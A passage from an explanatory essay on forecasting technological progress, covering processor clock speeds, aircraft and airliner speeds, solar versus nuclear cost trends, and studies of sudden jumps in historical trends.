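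The clock speed of Intel's desktop processors rose from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, or about 40 percent a year. Another twenty years at that rate would have taken it to about 3,000 gigahertz, but the fastest processor in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz. Transistor counts continued to double, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only when software can divide up its work.

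Here, unlike with bubble memory, every manufacturer depended on the part that had reached its limit, and nobody had a replacement ready. A forecaster in 2004 would have found warning signs of the stall in voltage and heat, but none in the fifteen years of excellent data on clock speed itself.

### An earlier change of pace

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) traced the cost of calculation back to clerks working by hand. Performance had improved since then by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace mechanical calculation and progress went from slow to very rapid.

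Two IBM machines illustrate how abrupt the change could be. According to Gallagher and colleagues, a calculator that IBM completed in 1948 with vacuum tubes had about 250 times the performance of its electromechanical predecessor of 1944. At one doubling every two years, that gain would have taken 16 years. The comparison does not account for the machines' cost, so the jump in Nordhaus's measure may have been a different size.

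When transistors later replaced vacuum tubes, and chips replaced separate transistors, the fast trend continued without such a large change of pace. A new paradigm can therefore change the growth rate or sustain it, and a forecaster in 1935 could not have used the record of mechanical calculators to predict which would happen.

### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. The name no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. The company says a typical design fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area than in the previous generation. Earlier generations normally doubled the number.

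Transistor counts look closer to trend because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's Rubin processor, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, about four times as many as the H100 had nearly four years earlier, which is still a doubling every two years. But Rubin has two large pieces of silicon and the H100 had one, so the number of transistors on each piece has only roughly doubled.

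The cost per transistor may have stopped following the trend long ago. In late 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which it stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, around 2012. The date is disputed, since figures Intel published in 2017 showed its own costs still falling. If Shah is right, Moore's law in its original sense, which was about the cheapest way to make a component, ended more than a decade ago. Most people now use the term to mean the transistor count, which is still roughly on trend.

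## Why did aircraft stop getting faster?

Processor clock speeds stalled because nobody could make chips run much faster without overheating them. Aircraft also stopped getting faster, even though a much faster airliner existed. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but almost no airline wanted to own one.

Record speed is the highest speed officially achieved by any aircraft, usually a military or research one. Cruising speed is how fast airliners fly in ordinary service. Both rose quickly in the first half of the twentieth century, but the record has not changed since 1976, and cruising speed has hardly changed since about 1960.

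### A jump and a change of slope

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records for crewed aircraft that took off under their own power. It finds one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976 that put the record more than ten years ahead of its trend. On 10 March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, reached 1,132 mph, beating the old record by more than 300 mph according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*. The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year, so AI Impacts puts the flight 19 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965.

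| Year | Aircraft | Record (mph) | Average yearly gain since the row above (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 7 | |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209, the last propeller aircraft to hold the record | 469 | 13 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor, the first jet to hold it | 606 | 21 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 822 | 22 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 | 310 in under seven months |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 | 103 |
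| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193 | 11 |

The 129 mph a year figure starts from the 1955 record, so it includes the jump. Even without the jump, the record rose by 103 mph a year from 1956 to 1965, more than six times the old rate. The change of slope therefore added about three times as much speed as the jump.

The Fairey Delta 2's jump in the speed record counts as a discontinuity only if earlier progress is treated as linear. The record was 127 mph in 1913 and grew by about 4.5 percent a year until 1955, and the Fairey Delta 2 was only six or seven years ahead of that exponential trend. The change in slope is harder to dismiss, although it lasted less than ten years.

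More surprisingly, the switch from propellers to jets hardly shows in the speed records. The Meteor's record equaled about ten years of progress at the previous rate and came six and a half years after the previous record. There were no official records during the war, so the data could hide a brief jump, but the yearly gain in the first decade of jet records was still only 22 mph. The big acceleration came when engineers combined jet engines with thin wings and afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, to build aircraft that flew well past the speed of sound. The new paradigm made faster progress possible about ten years before it happened. Land speed followed a similar pattern. AI Impacts reports that the yearly gain in land speed went from 1.8 to 164 mph soon after the first jet-propelled car.

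### A limit that engineers saw coming

Engineers began work on the jet while propeller aircraft were still improving. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant calls their reason a "presumptive anomaly". He uses the term for cases where scientific theory implies that a working technology will fail under future conditions, or that something quite different would work much better.

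The limit on propellers follows from simple geometry. The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while also moving in a circle, so its speed through the air is

√(V² + R²)

where V is the aircraft's forward speed and R is the speed of the tip around the circle. Suppose R is 600 mph and the speed of sound at that altitude is 700 mph. The tips reach the speed of sound when the aircraft is flying at only about 360 mph. Beyond that point, more and more of the engine's power goes into shock waves instead of thrust. A slower propeller postpones the problem but has to be larger or have more blades to produce the same thrust.

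Adding power was an inefficient way to make aircraft faster. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows roughly with the cube of speed, so ten times the power makes an aircraft only about 2.2 times as fast. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* reports that piston engines did achieve a tenfold increase, from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945.

In 1928 Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, was considering flight at 500 mph, when British fighters flew at about 150. He and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently concluded that high speed required getting rid of the propeller. Neither worked for a major engine manufacturer. Established experts had reasons for doubt. According to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*, the best early gas turbine by General Electric's Sanford Moss had used four times as much fuel per horsepower as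 a piston engine. Moss turned to superchargers for piston engines. Whittle's design needed a compressor that raised air pressure fourfold, when existing ones raised it 2.5 times, and a combustion chamber that burned fuel ten times as intensely as the best boilers.

The theory was right about propellers. In 1989 Rare Bear, a heavily modified piston-engined fighter, reached 528 mph, only 59 mph faster than the Me 209 had flown fifty years earlier.

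*The structure of invention* lists Constant among the writers who explain new technologies by variation and selection. The turbojet fits that explanation if theory counts as an easier substitute for flight tests, like Durand and Lesley's wind tunnel. Theory ruled out fast propeller aircraft before anyone had built one. But it did not show what should replace them, and engineers tried turbopropellers, rockets and several kinds of jet.

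### Fixed wheels or retractable ones

Theory was less helpful with the landing gear. In the early 1930s Jack Northrop, one of the most advanced American designers, built a series of fast aircraft with fixed wheels inside streamlined covers that looked like trousers, although a racing aeroplane had folded its wheels away in 1920. In *The Retractable Airplane Landing Gear and the Northrop "Anomaly"* (1994), Walter Vincenti, the historian of the propeller tests, concluded that fixed wheels were a sensible choice at the time, even though retractable ones seem the obvious choice for a fast aircraft today.

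Invented figures show why. Suppose a folding mechanism weighs 100 kilograms more than a fixed one. If the aircraft's lift is ten times its drag, carrying the extra weight adds about 10 kilograms of drag at any speed. Folding the wheels away removes 5 kilograms of drag at 150 mph, compared with leaving them in streamlined covers, and this saving grows with the square of speed. The two sides balance when

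5 × (v / 150)² = 10, or v ≈ 212 mph

Below that speed, Northrop's wheels are better. At 300 mph, the folding wheels remove twice as much drag as they add. Real designers also had to consider price, reliability and the risk of landing with the wheels up, and they could not measure most of these in advance.

Other firms were trying wheels that folded into the wings, the body or the engine housings, sometimes with part of the tyre left exposed. As speeds rose, retractable gear became standard on fast aircraft, and Northrop adopted it too. Vincenti regarded this as blind variation in Campbell's sense, because capable engineers with similar knowledge made different choices and only experience showed which would last. The result also depended on progress in engines. If they had stopped improving in 1932, fixed gear with trouser fairings might well have won.

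### The designs that others copied

By the late 1930s one combination of these features had become standard for airliners. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 had a metal body, a single wing, two piston engines and retractable gear. By 1956 Douglas had scaled it up through several models into the DC-7, which was twice as fast and had five times the range and take-off weight.

Frenken and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, measured how closely 143 airliner designs followed one another. They recorded each aircraft's engine power, wingspan, length, take-off weight, speed and range, and calculated the 30 ratios between these six figures. Dividing each ratio by their sum gives 30 shares that add up to 1. If an earlier design has shares pᵢ and a later one has shares qᵢ, the distance between them is

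I = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If engineers double all six figures, the later aircraft is a larger copy of the earlier one, so the ratios stay the same and I is zero. A high value of I means that the engineers changed the proportions.

The DC-3 set a new direction for Douglas, and the Boeing 707 of 1957, with its jet engines and swept wings, did the same for Boeing. But the rest of the industry most closely followed later designs, such as the four-engined DC-4 of 1942 and the twin-engined Boeing 767 of 1981. The industry took about thirty years after the 707 to converge on common proportions. This agrees with Anderson and Tushman's observation that the original breakthrough never became the dominant design.

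A weakness of the measure is that the shares depend on the units. Frenken and Leydesdorff give weight in kilograms, so two ratios, weight to length and weight to wingspan, make up 74 percent of the DC-3's total, while speed and range hardly count. If weight were in tonnes, the shares would be quite different. But this calculation is not the only evidence that a few layouts were influential. Air & Space Magazine's *How the 747 Got Its Hump* points out that most large jets, even from rival firms, have the same swept wings with engines hanging below and in front of them.

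### When speed paid for itself

Early jets were expensive to run, but airlines bought them anyway. Paul Peeters and colleagues at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR estimated in 2005 that the first jets burned at least twice as much fuel per seat as the last piston airliners. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft*, Britain's Comet began the first commercial jet service in 1952, and its fatal crashes left an opening in the market for the 707.

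Yamazaki, in *民間航空機における技術と産業の社会的発展*, compares Douglas's propeller-driven DC-7C, which cruised at about 340 mph, with its jet-powered DC-8, which cruised at 560 mph or more. Passengers liked shorter flights, and speed also lowered costs. A 100-seat aircraft produces 34,000 seat-miles an hour at 340 mph and 56,000 at 560 mph, so the airline can spread an hour of crew wages and the price of the aircraft over 65 percent more seat-miles. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, found that speed multiplied by seats rose enough with each successive aircraft to reduce the operating cost per passenger-mile.

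Until about 1960, the aircraft with the lowest costs was often also the fastest. That changed as airliners approached the speed of sound, which is about 660 mph at cruising altitude. Air accelerates as it passes over a wing, so some of it becomes supersonic before the aircraft does. The resulting shock waves make a typical airliner's drag rise steeply above about 85 percent of the speed of sound, or 560 mph. Swept wings increase the speed at which this happens but cannot prevent it.

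The fuel that a jet burns per mile is proportional to

W × c / (V × L/D)

where W is the aircraft's weight, c is the fuel its engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, V is its speed and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. Higher speed reduces fuel per mile if nothing else changes, because the engines run for less time. But Concorde's lift was only about seven times its drag, compared with about seventeen times for a Boeing 747. That cancelled almost the whole benefit of flying 2.4 times as fast. Concorde's engines also burned nearly twice as much fuel for the same thrust, and the aircraft weighed about twice as much per seat. It ended up using at least three times as much fuel per seat as a 747.

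### Concorde worked, but few airlines wanted it

Concorde first flew in 1969 and carried passengers for 27 years. Britain and France built twenty, and fourteen entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines. Frenken and Leydesdorff class Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev 144 as "failures". They use the word for designs that differed radically from existing aircraft and that other firms did not copy, even if the aircraft did exactly what its engineers intended.

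Aircraft stopped getting faster partly because each increase in speed saved less time. A 3,500-mile flight takes about 10.3 hours in a propeller aircraft at 340 mph and 6.3 hours in a jet at 560 mph, which is four hours less. Concorde, at 1,350 mph, cut the flight to 2.6 hours. That saved another 3.7 hours, slightly less than the change from propellers to jets, although the increase in speed was much larger. If a Concorde ticket cost $3,000 more than an ordinary one, a passenger would have to value each hour saved at about $800 to justify buying it.

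Noise restricted the market further. A supersonic aircraft produces a sonic boom that is heard on the ground all along its path, so the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Concorde's engines were also very loud at take-off, and legal disputes kept it out of New York until late 1977. Ordinary airliners could meet noise rules with engines that move a lot of air slowly past the core. These engines also save fuel, but their wide fans create too much drag for a Mach 2 aircraft.

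The commercial case for Concorde was already weak before the oil crisis. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on the aircraft in January 1973, nine months before oil prices soared, and expensive fuel then made the case weaker. There was some demand for speed, since British Airways eventually made an operating profit on its Concordes, but it had paid almost nothing for some of them. Ticket sales on that scale could not have covered the cost of developing the aircraft.

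Airlines also turned down a faster aircraft that would not have caused a sonic boom. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound, 15 to 20 percent faster than other airliners. Airlines preferred lower costs, and Boeing dropped the plane the following year. Boeing used much of the same technology in the 787, which cruises at about the speed of the early jets but burns about 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it replaced.

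Airliners kept becoming more fuel-efficient after they stopped getting faster. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 1999 that new airliners used about 70 percent less fuel per seat than jets of forty years earlier. That comparison overstates progress because it starts with the Comet 4, an inefficient jet. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the fuel the average new jet needed to carry a given load a given distance fell by 41 percent from 1970 to 2019, or about 1 percent a year. Engineers were still finding improvements, but fuel efficiency improved far more slowly than cruising speed once had.

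### Why nobody has beaten the SR-71

Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still gives the SR-71, an American spy plane, as the fastest crewed jet. Going faster means surviving more heat. Where the air comes to rest against an aircraft, its temperature in kelvins is roughly

T × (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising altitude T is about 217 kelvins, or −56°C. This gives about 117°C at Mach 2, near the limit for Concorde's aluminium, and nearly 390°C at Mach 3.2, which is why Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium.

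Engineers could have built faster aircraft. The rocket-powered X-15 reached 4,520 mph in 1967, although its flights do not count here because a bomber carried it into the air. But air forces lost interest in speed because missiles could bring down fast, high-flying bombers and satellites could photograph enemy territory without a pilot. Military designers later put more effort into avoiding radar.

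### When buyers stop paying for the measure

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. A strong trend supported this estimate, as cruising speed had grown by about 5 percent a year between the DC-3 in 1936 and the DC-8 in 1959. If that growth had continued, an airliner in 2026 would fly at about 18,000 mph, slightly faster than a satellite in low orbit.

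Airliners stopped getting faster because physics made each extra mile an hour more expensive, and buyers decided that it was no longer worth the price. Physics alone does not explain why this forecast failed, because military aircraft were breaking records just as airliner speeds levelled off. Lock-in may also have played a part, since airports and manufacturers had adapted to subsonic jets, but the Sonic Cruiser would have used the same airports and still found no buyers.

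A change in prices or rules could restart such a trend. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and Boom Supersonic has been developing an airliner to fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound. If airlines still buy very few supersonic aircraft once they can fly them over land, that will be good evidence that cost mattered more than the ban.

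A forecaster in 1960 could have used airlines' accounts to judge whether flying another 100 mph faster was likely to raise or lower the cost of a seat. This was the useful evidence about the coming plateau in cruising speeds, which could not have been predicted from the record of past speeds.

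## Why did solar power get cheaper faster than nuclear power?

Demand for cheaper electricity has never gone away, unlike airlines' demand for speed. Solar panels and nuclear reactors both supply electricity, and governments have spent heavily on both. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of solar power has fallen more than a thousandfold since its first commercial use in 1958, while the cost of nuclear power has risen. Rapid growth alone cannot explain the difference, because nuclear output grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar output has grown in recent decades.

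The two products are not perfect substitutes, since panels produce nothing at night. The solar costs here leave out batteries and backup plants.

### What made solar modules cheap

Manufacturers price solar modules, which are finished panels, by the watts they produce in full sun. In the mid-1970s a watt cost more than 100 dollars in today's money. By late 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, a fall of roughly 13 percent a year. The world's installed capacity doubled about 23 times over the same period, so the price fell by about 26 percent per doubling. Published estimates of this fall per doubling, called the learning rate, are usually between 20 and 25 percent. The 2024 price slightly exaggerates the long-run decline, because many manufacturers were selling at a loss.

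The cost per watt depends on three things that engineers can improve more or less separately:

C = A / (1000 × η × y)

A is the cost of making a square metre of module, η is the share of sunlight it converts to electricity, and y is the share of production that passes inspection. The 1,000 is the power of full sunlight in watts per square metre. At 200 dollars a square metre, 10 percent efficiency and an 80 percent pass rate, a watt costs 2.50 dollars. At 50 dollars a square metre, 20 percent efficiency and a 95 percent pass rate, it costs 26 cents.

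Because the factors multiply, it is hard to say how much each one contributed. In this example, doubling efficiency accounts for 56 percent of the saving if it happens before anything else changes, but only 12 percent if it happens last. Different methods can therefore give different explanations of the same price history.

In 2006 the energy researcher Gregory Nemet attributed 43 percent of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30 percent to better efficiency and 12 percent to cheaper silicon. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, derived equations to divide the change in cost among its causes. In a conference summary, Trancik also attributes almost 30 percent of the fall in those years to efficiency, but ranks it as the largest cause. In their analysis, economies of scale played a larger role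 after 2001.

Cell efficiency matters for the argument over Wright's law because most of the improvements in it did not come from making panels. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, counts 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency and credits 10 of them to government and university research programmes, which had no large factories to learn from. Almost all of the twenty most important improvements date from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Manufacturers then spent decades working out how to make such cells cheaply.

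They could do so because governments created a market. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity. MIT News, reporting on work by Kavlak and colleagues, describes such policies as critical to the fall in costs. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this kind of analysis overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Both can be right, because an equation can divide a past fall in cost among its causes without showing that the fall was inevitable.

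### The panels that lost

Most solar modules use crystalline silicon cut into wafers. Thin-film modules use a layer of light-absorbing material a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. This layer takes less material and can be deposited directly on glass, so for decades many researchers expected thin films to become the dominant technology.

Thin-film solar panels had their best chance when demand outran the supply of purified silicon. The price of silicon rose more than tenfold in a few years, to over $400 a kilogram in 2008, and module prices stopped falling. The Californian firm Solyndra, which made panels from glass tubes coated with a thin film, received a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. New silicon plants then opened, the price of silicon collapsed, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. Thin films had about a sixth of the market in 2009 and have only a few percent now, nearly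 all of it cadmium telluride panels from First Solar.

Investors in thin film had mistaken a temporary shortage for a limit of crystalline silicon technology. Crystalline silicon cells also kept changing. Manufacturers replaced wafers made of many small crystals with single-crystal ones, and most of them switched to a new cell design twice in about ten years. The price curve doesn't show any of these contests, just as the transistor count didn't show MOS replacing bipolar chips.

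### Why most reactors use ordinary water

In a light-water reactor, ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers in the 1950s had several alternatives, including heavy water (whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron), graphite cooled by gas, and liquid sodium. Light-water reactors now make up around nine-tenths of the world's nuclear capacity.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) explains this with Arthur's model of lock-in. The US Navy wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear program, chose light water because it allowed a compact core. When the government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team already had a suitable design. According to Physics Today, they adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running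 less than four years after construction began.

Light-water reactors had years of naval development behind them by the time other designs were ready for sale. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse extended that lead by selling light-water plants at fixed prices that turned out to be well below cost. Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that the owner of a better technology can escape lock-in by subsidising its first users, but in this case the companies that were already ahead subsidised their customers. In 1969 France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and switched to light water.

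Cowan shows convincingly how light-water reactors came to dominate, but it is harder to establish that they were the worse technology. Gas-cooled reactors turn a larger share of their heat into electricity, and heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium. But the United States already had enrichment plants from its weapons programme, so the need for enriched fuel was less of a drawback there. Britain stayed with gas cooling and had serious trouble. Its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, first produced power in 1983. Lock-in may have kept the industry from adopting a better reactor, but it does not explain why several kinds of reactor ran late and over budget.

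### Did reactor costs have to rise?

Reactors in France became more expensive as the country built more of them, although France had seemed the country most likely to cut costs with practice. One state utility ordered 58 light-water reactors of a few standard types, under stable rules. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler found that construction costs per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, had roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last, which he called "negative learning". Figures that France's national auditor published in 2012 imply that they about doubled. Much of the increase came when the utility moved to a larger or newly designed model.

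Jessica Lovering and colleagues replied in 2016 with data on 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs fell steeply until the mid-1960s and then soared. Costs in France, Canada and several other countries rose much more gently, and South Korea's roughly halved between the early 1970s and 2008. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

Their critics, including Grubler, answered that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been audited. They also objected to Lovering and colleagues' use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly and incurred no interest. If a builder spends money evenly over the construction period and pays 7 percent interest, the interest adds about 20 percent to the overnight cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 45 percent if it takes ten. A delay from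 five years to ten therefore makes the plant about a fifth more expensive without changing its overnight cost.

South Korea's record suggests that reactors don't have to get more expensive over time, and China now builds them for a fraction of Western prices. But Korean costs took more than thirty years to halve, a fall of about 2 percent a year, and that is one of the best results any country has reported. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about 35 billion dollars, more than twice the original estimate.

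### Danish blacksmiths and American aerospace firms

Wind power is a closer comparison, because two countries developed the same technology in different ways. In 2003 Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe contrasted bricolage, or making do with what is at hand, with the pursuit of a breakthrough.

The Danish wind industry began with carpenters, blacksmiths and makers of farm machinery. In the late 1970s they were selling heavy three-bladed turbines of a few dozen kilowatts, based on a Danish machine from the 1950s. Owners published figures on output and breakdowns, so a bad design soon lost customers. A national test station had to approve each model before buyers could claim a subsidy, and its engineers shared what they learned with the manufacturers. Each new model was somewhat larger than the last.

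In the United States, NASA and aerospace companies such as Boeing tried to go straight to turbines of two or three megawatts. They relied on aerodynamic theory and chose light, flexible structures, usually with two blades. The prototypes suffered mechanical failures and never led to a commercial product, although the programme had several times as much public money as the Danish one. When California's tax credits led to a wind farm boom in the 1980s, Danish firms supplied a large share of the turbines.

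National differences in subsidies and customers could account for some of this. However, Danish utilities also built two large turbines of 630 kilowatts around 1980, and no industry grew out of those either. Germany's three-megawatt Growian, finished in 1983, ran for only a few hundred hours. The largest offshore turbines now exceed 15 megawatts, so the American engineers were right about the eventual size, but they tried to build large turbines before anyone knew how smaller ones broke.

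### Counting the trials

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) try to explain why learning rates differ so much between energy technologies. They classify each technology by its design complexity and how much suppliers must customise it for each site. Solar modules are simple and look the same everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and partly custom-built. According to IIT Delhi, the comparison covers 12 technologies, and engineers can hardly simulate the most complex ones or test them in a laboratory.

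They use "complexity" to mean the links between parts, as McNerney and colleagues do. Schmidt gives Roberts two examples in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* A larger battery of the same voltage works in a phone without other changes, but longer blades on a wind turbine may eventually wreck the machine. Customisation also slows learning, because it makes lessons harder to reuse. A biomass plant is a fairly ordinary boiler and turbine, but its design depends on the local fuel, so a lesson from a plant that burns straw may be of little use in one that burns wood.

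Large units also give engineers fewer chances to try anything.

| | Solar module | Wind turbine | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 500 watts | 5 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Units in one gigawatt | 2 million | 200 | 1 |
| Wait to see whether a change works | days to months | a year or more | often ten years or more |

A trial is a change to the production line, such as a thinner wire for slicing silicon, so two million identical panels don't count as two million trials. Suppose a solar factory tests one change a week, while a reactor builder can test a new design only every five years. After twenty years, the factory has made about 1,000 trials and the reactor builder four. Counting from the first trial, the factory's total has doubled about ten times and the reactor builder's twice. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent for both, the factory's costs fall by 89 percent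 and the reactor builder's by 36 percent.

Progress seems to be fastest when a product is simple but takes many steps to make. Simplicity alone is not enough, as Schmidt points out that a stone axe takes about five steps to make, which leaves little to improve, whereas a solar module takes hundreds.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues tested how unit size affects learning rates across a wide range of energy technologies in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020). Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates, even when they counted units instead of total capacity to exclude the savings from making each unit bigger. But size explained only about a third of the variation. Nuclear power is one of the two most extreme cases in their data, so it helps create the pattern and cannot independently confirm it.

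Rockets are hard for this theory to explain. They are large and complex, yet *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law almost perfectly and have fallen faster since about 2010. The decline probably sped up because companies learned to land and reuse boosters. SpaceX launched more than 130 rockets in 2024, so its engineers see the results of a change within weeks. The speed at which costs fall may therefore depend on how often engineers can test changes, and making small units is only the most common way to test often.

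It also matters whether builders share what they learn. One country may build two reactors of one type and another country two of a different type, with little exchange between them. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ widely depending on whether the forecaster assumes that experience spreads between countries and designs.

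### Experts against trend lines

The economic models that inform climate policy greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80 percent, compared with 23 percent under the average projection.

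Many of these models used Wright's law, but their builders also limited how fast solar power could spread and set floors on its cost, partly to keep the models from producing implausibly sudden transitions. Real costs fell below several of these floors. A plain Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came much closer to the actual costs. Way and colleagues add that modellers intend these figures as projections rather than forecasts, though policymakers could easily have taken them as forecasts.

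*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts with statistical models more directly. It takes forecasts that experts had made over the previous decade or so for six energy technologies, generates forecasts for the same technologies from Moore's and Wright's laws, and checks both against costs in 2019. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* summarises the results. The models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, and their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain the true cost. Both methods were too pessimistic in five cases out of six.

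The test was small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years, and the researchers do not claim that models always outperform experts. But other comparisons also count against expert forecasts. Expert forecasts collected for a study of electric trucks put battery packs at around 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but prices had reached that level by 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. Ajay Gambhir, a climate economist, suggested to Quartz that experts may hold back because predicting an 80 percent fall in ten years risks ridicule, even when such a fall has happened before.

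Experts have both overestimated and underestimated costs. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times what their builders had estimated. For 2030, Meng and colleagues' trend models forecast lower costs than experts do for modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. If the models are right again, experts are still too pessimistic about technologies like solar and too optimistic about technologies like nuclear reactors.

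### Knowing which curve to trust

Way and colleagues divide technologies into two groups before extrapolating any cost trends. Costs in the larger group, which includes fossil fuels, have stayed roughly flat for decades. Costs in the smaller group fall exponentially, and they argue that the rate of decline is predictable even though the particular inventions behind it are not. Assuming rapid deployment, their 95 percent range for the cost of solar power in 2050 is about 2 to 40 dollars per megawatt-hour.

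By 2010, it was clear from solar power's cost record which group it belonged to. The record of American reactors in 1967 was misleading. Costs had been falling for a decade, partly because plants were getting bigger and partly because manufacturers were selling at a loss, and a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected very cheap nuclear power. The way companies built the plants was a reason to doubt that forecast, because each new order was for a plant much larger than any in operation, and builders were committing to designs before seeing how the previous ones worked.

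The same choice now arises with small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories. A common engineering rule is that a plant's cost grows with its size raised to the power 0.6, so a reactor a quarter as large costs about 1.74 times as much per kilowatt. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the sixth small reactor would be as cheap per kilowatt as the large one, but at 5 percent it would take about 1,800 reactors to get there. Hardly any small modular reactors exist, so past data on them can't settle which rate applies. In 2023 the American company NuScale and its customers cancelled their first project after its estimated cost rose from 5.3 to 9.3 billion dollars.

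Experts may be more useful for judging designs than for guessing prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate the complexity and customisation of each component, and analysts convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. For solar panels, wind turbines and concentrated solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs. However, the specialists already knew how those three technologies had turned out, so predicting costs that are not yet known will be a harder test.

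AI development resembles both solar manufacturing and reactor construction. Researchers can run thousands of small training experiments, chips come off production lines, and a company can update a released model within days. The largest training runs are more like reactors, since each takes months and ties up an enormous amount of equipment, leaving room for only a few attempts a year. The data centres that house them also need sites, permits and power connections. But AI developers have an advantage that reactor builders lacked, because they can often estimate from a series of small runs how a large one will perform. This lets them do most of their search in small runs when the estimates hold, but if a method works in small runs and fails in large ones, they can learn only as fast as they can complete the largest runs.

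## How often do technologies jump ahead of their trends?

The histories of chips, aircraft and energy include a few sudden jumps, such as the arrival of vacuum-tube calculators, but three industries are too few to show how common jumps are. In the largest study of the question, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis, and found jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them.

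### Finding jumps and counting the years

Researchers at AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They dropped many for lack of data. They also ignored measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because anyone could invent endless such jumps.

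To convert an advance into years, they divided the gain by the past yearly rate of progress and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years since the last value

In the earlier example, where the measure had been gaining two units a year, this gives 200/2 − 5 = 95 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms.

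The number of years by which an advance is early depends heavily on the past rate of progress. If the measure had been gaining one unit a year instead of two, the same advance would be 195 years early, and AI Impacts would class the jump as large (at least a hundred years) rather than moderate.

Some trends were so noisy or had so little data that a value far from the fitted line was not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the ones that did "robust". Of the 88 jumps it found, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends but came from only ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

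### The ten clearest jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

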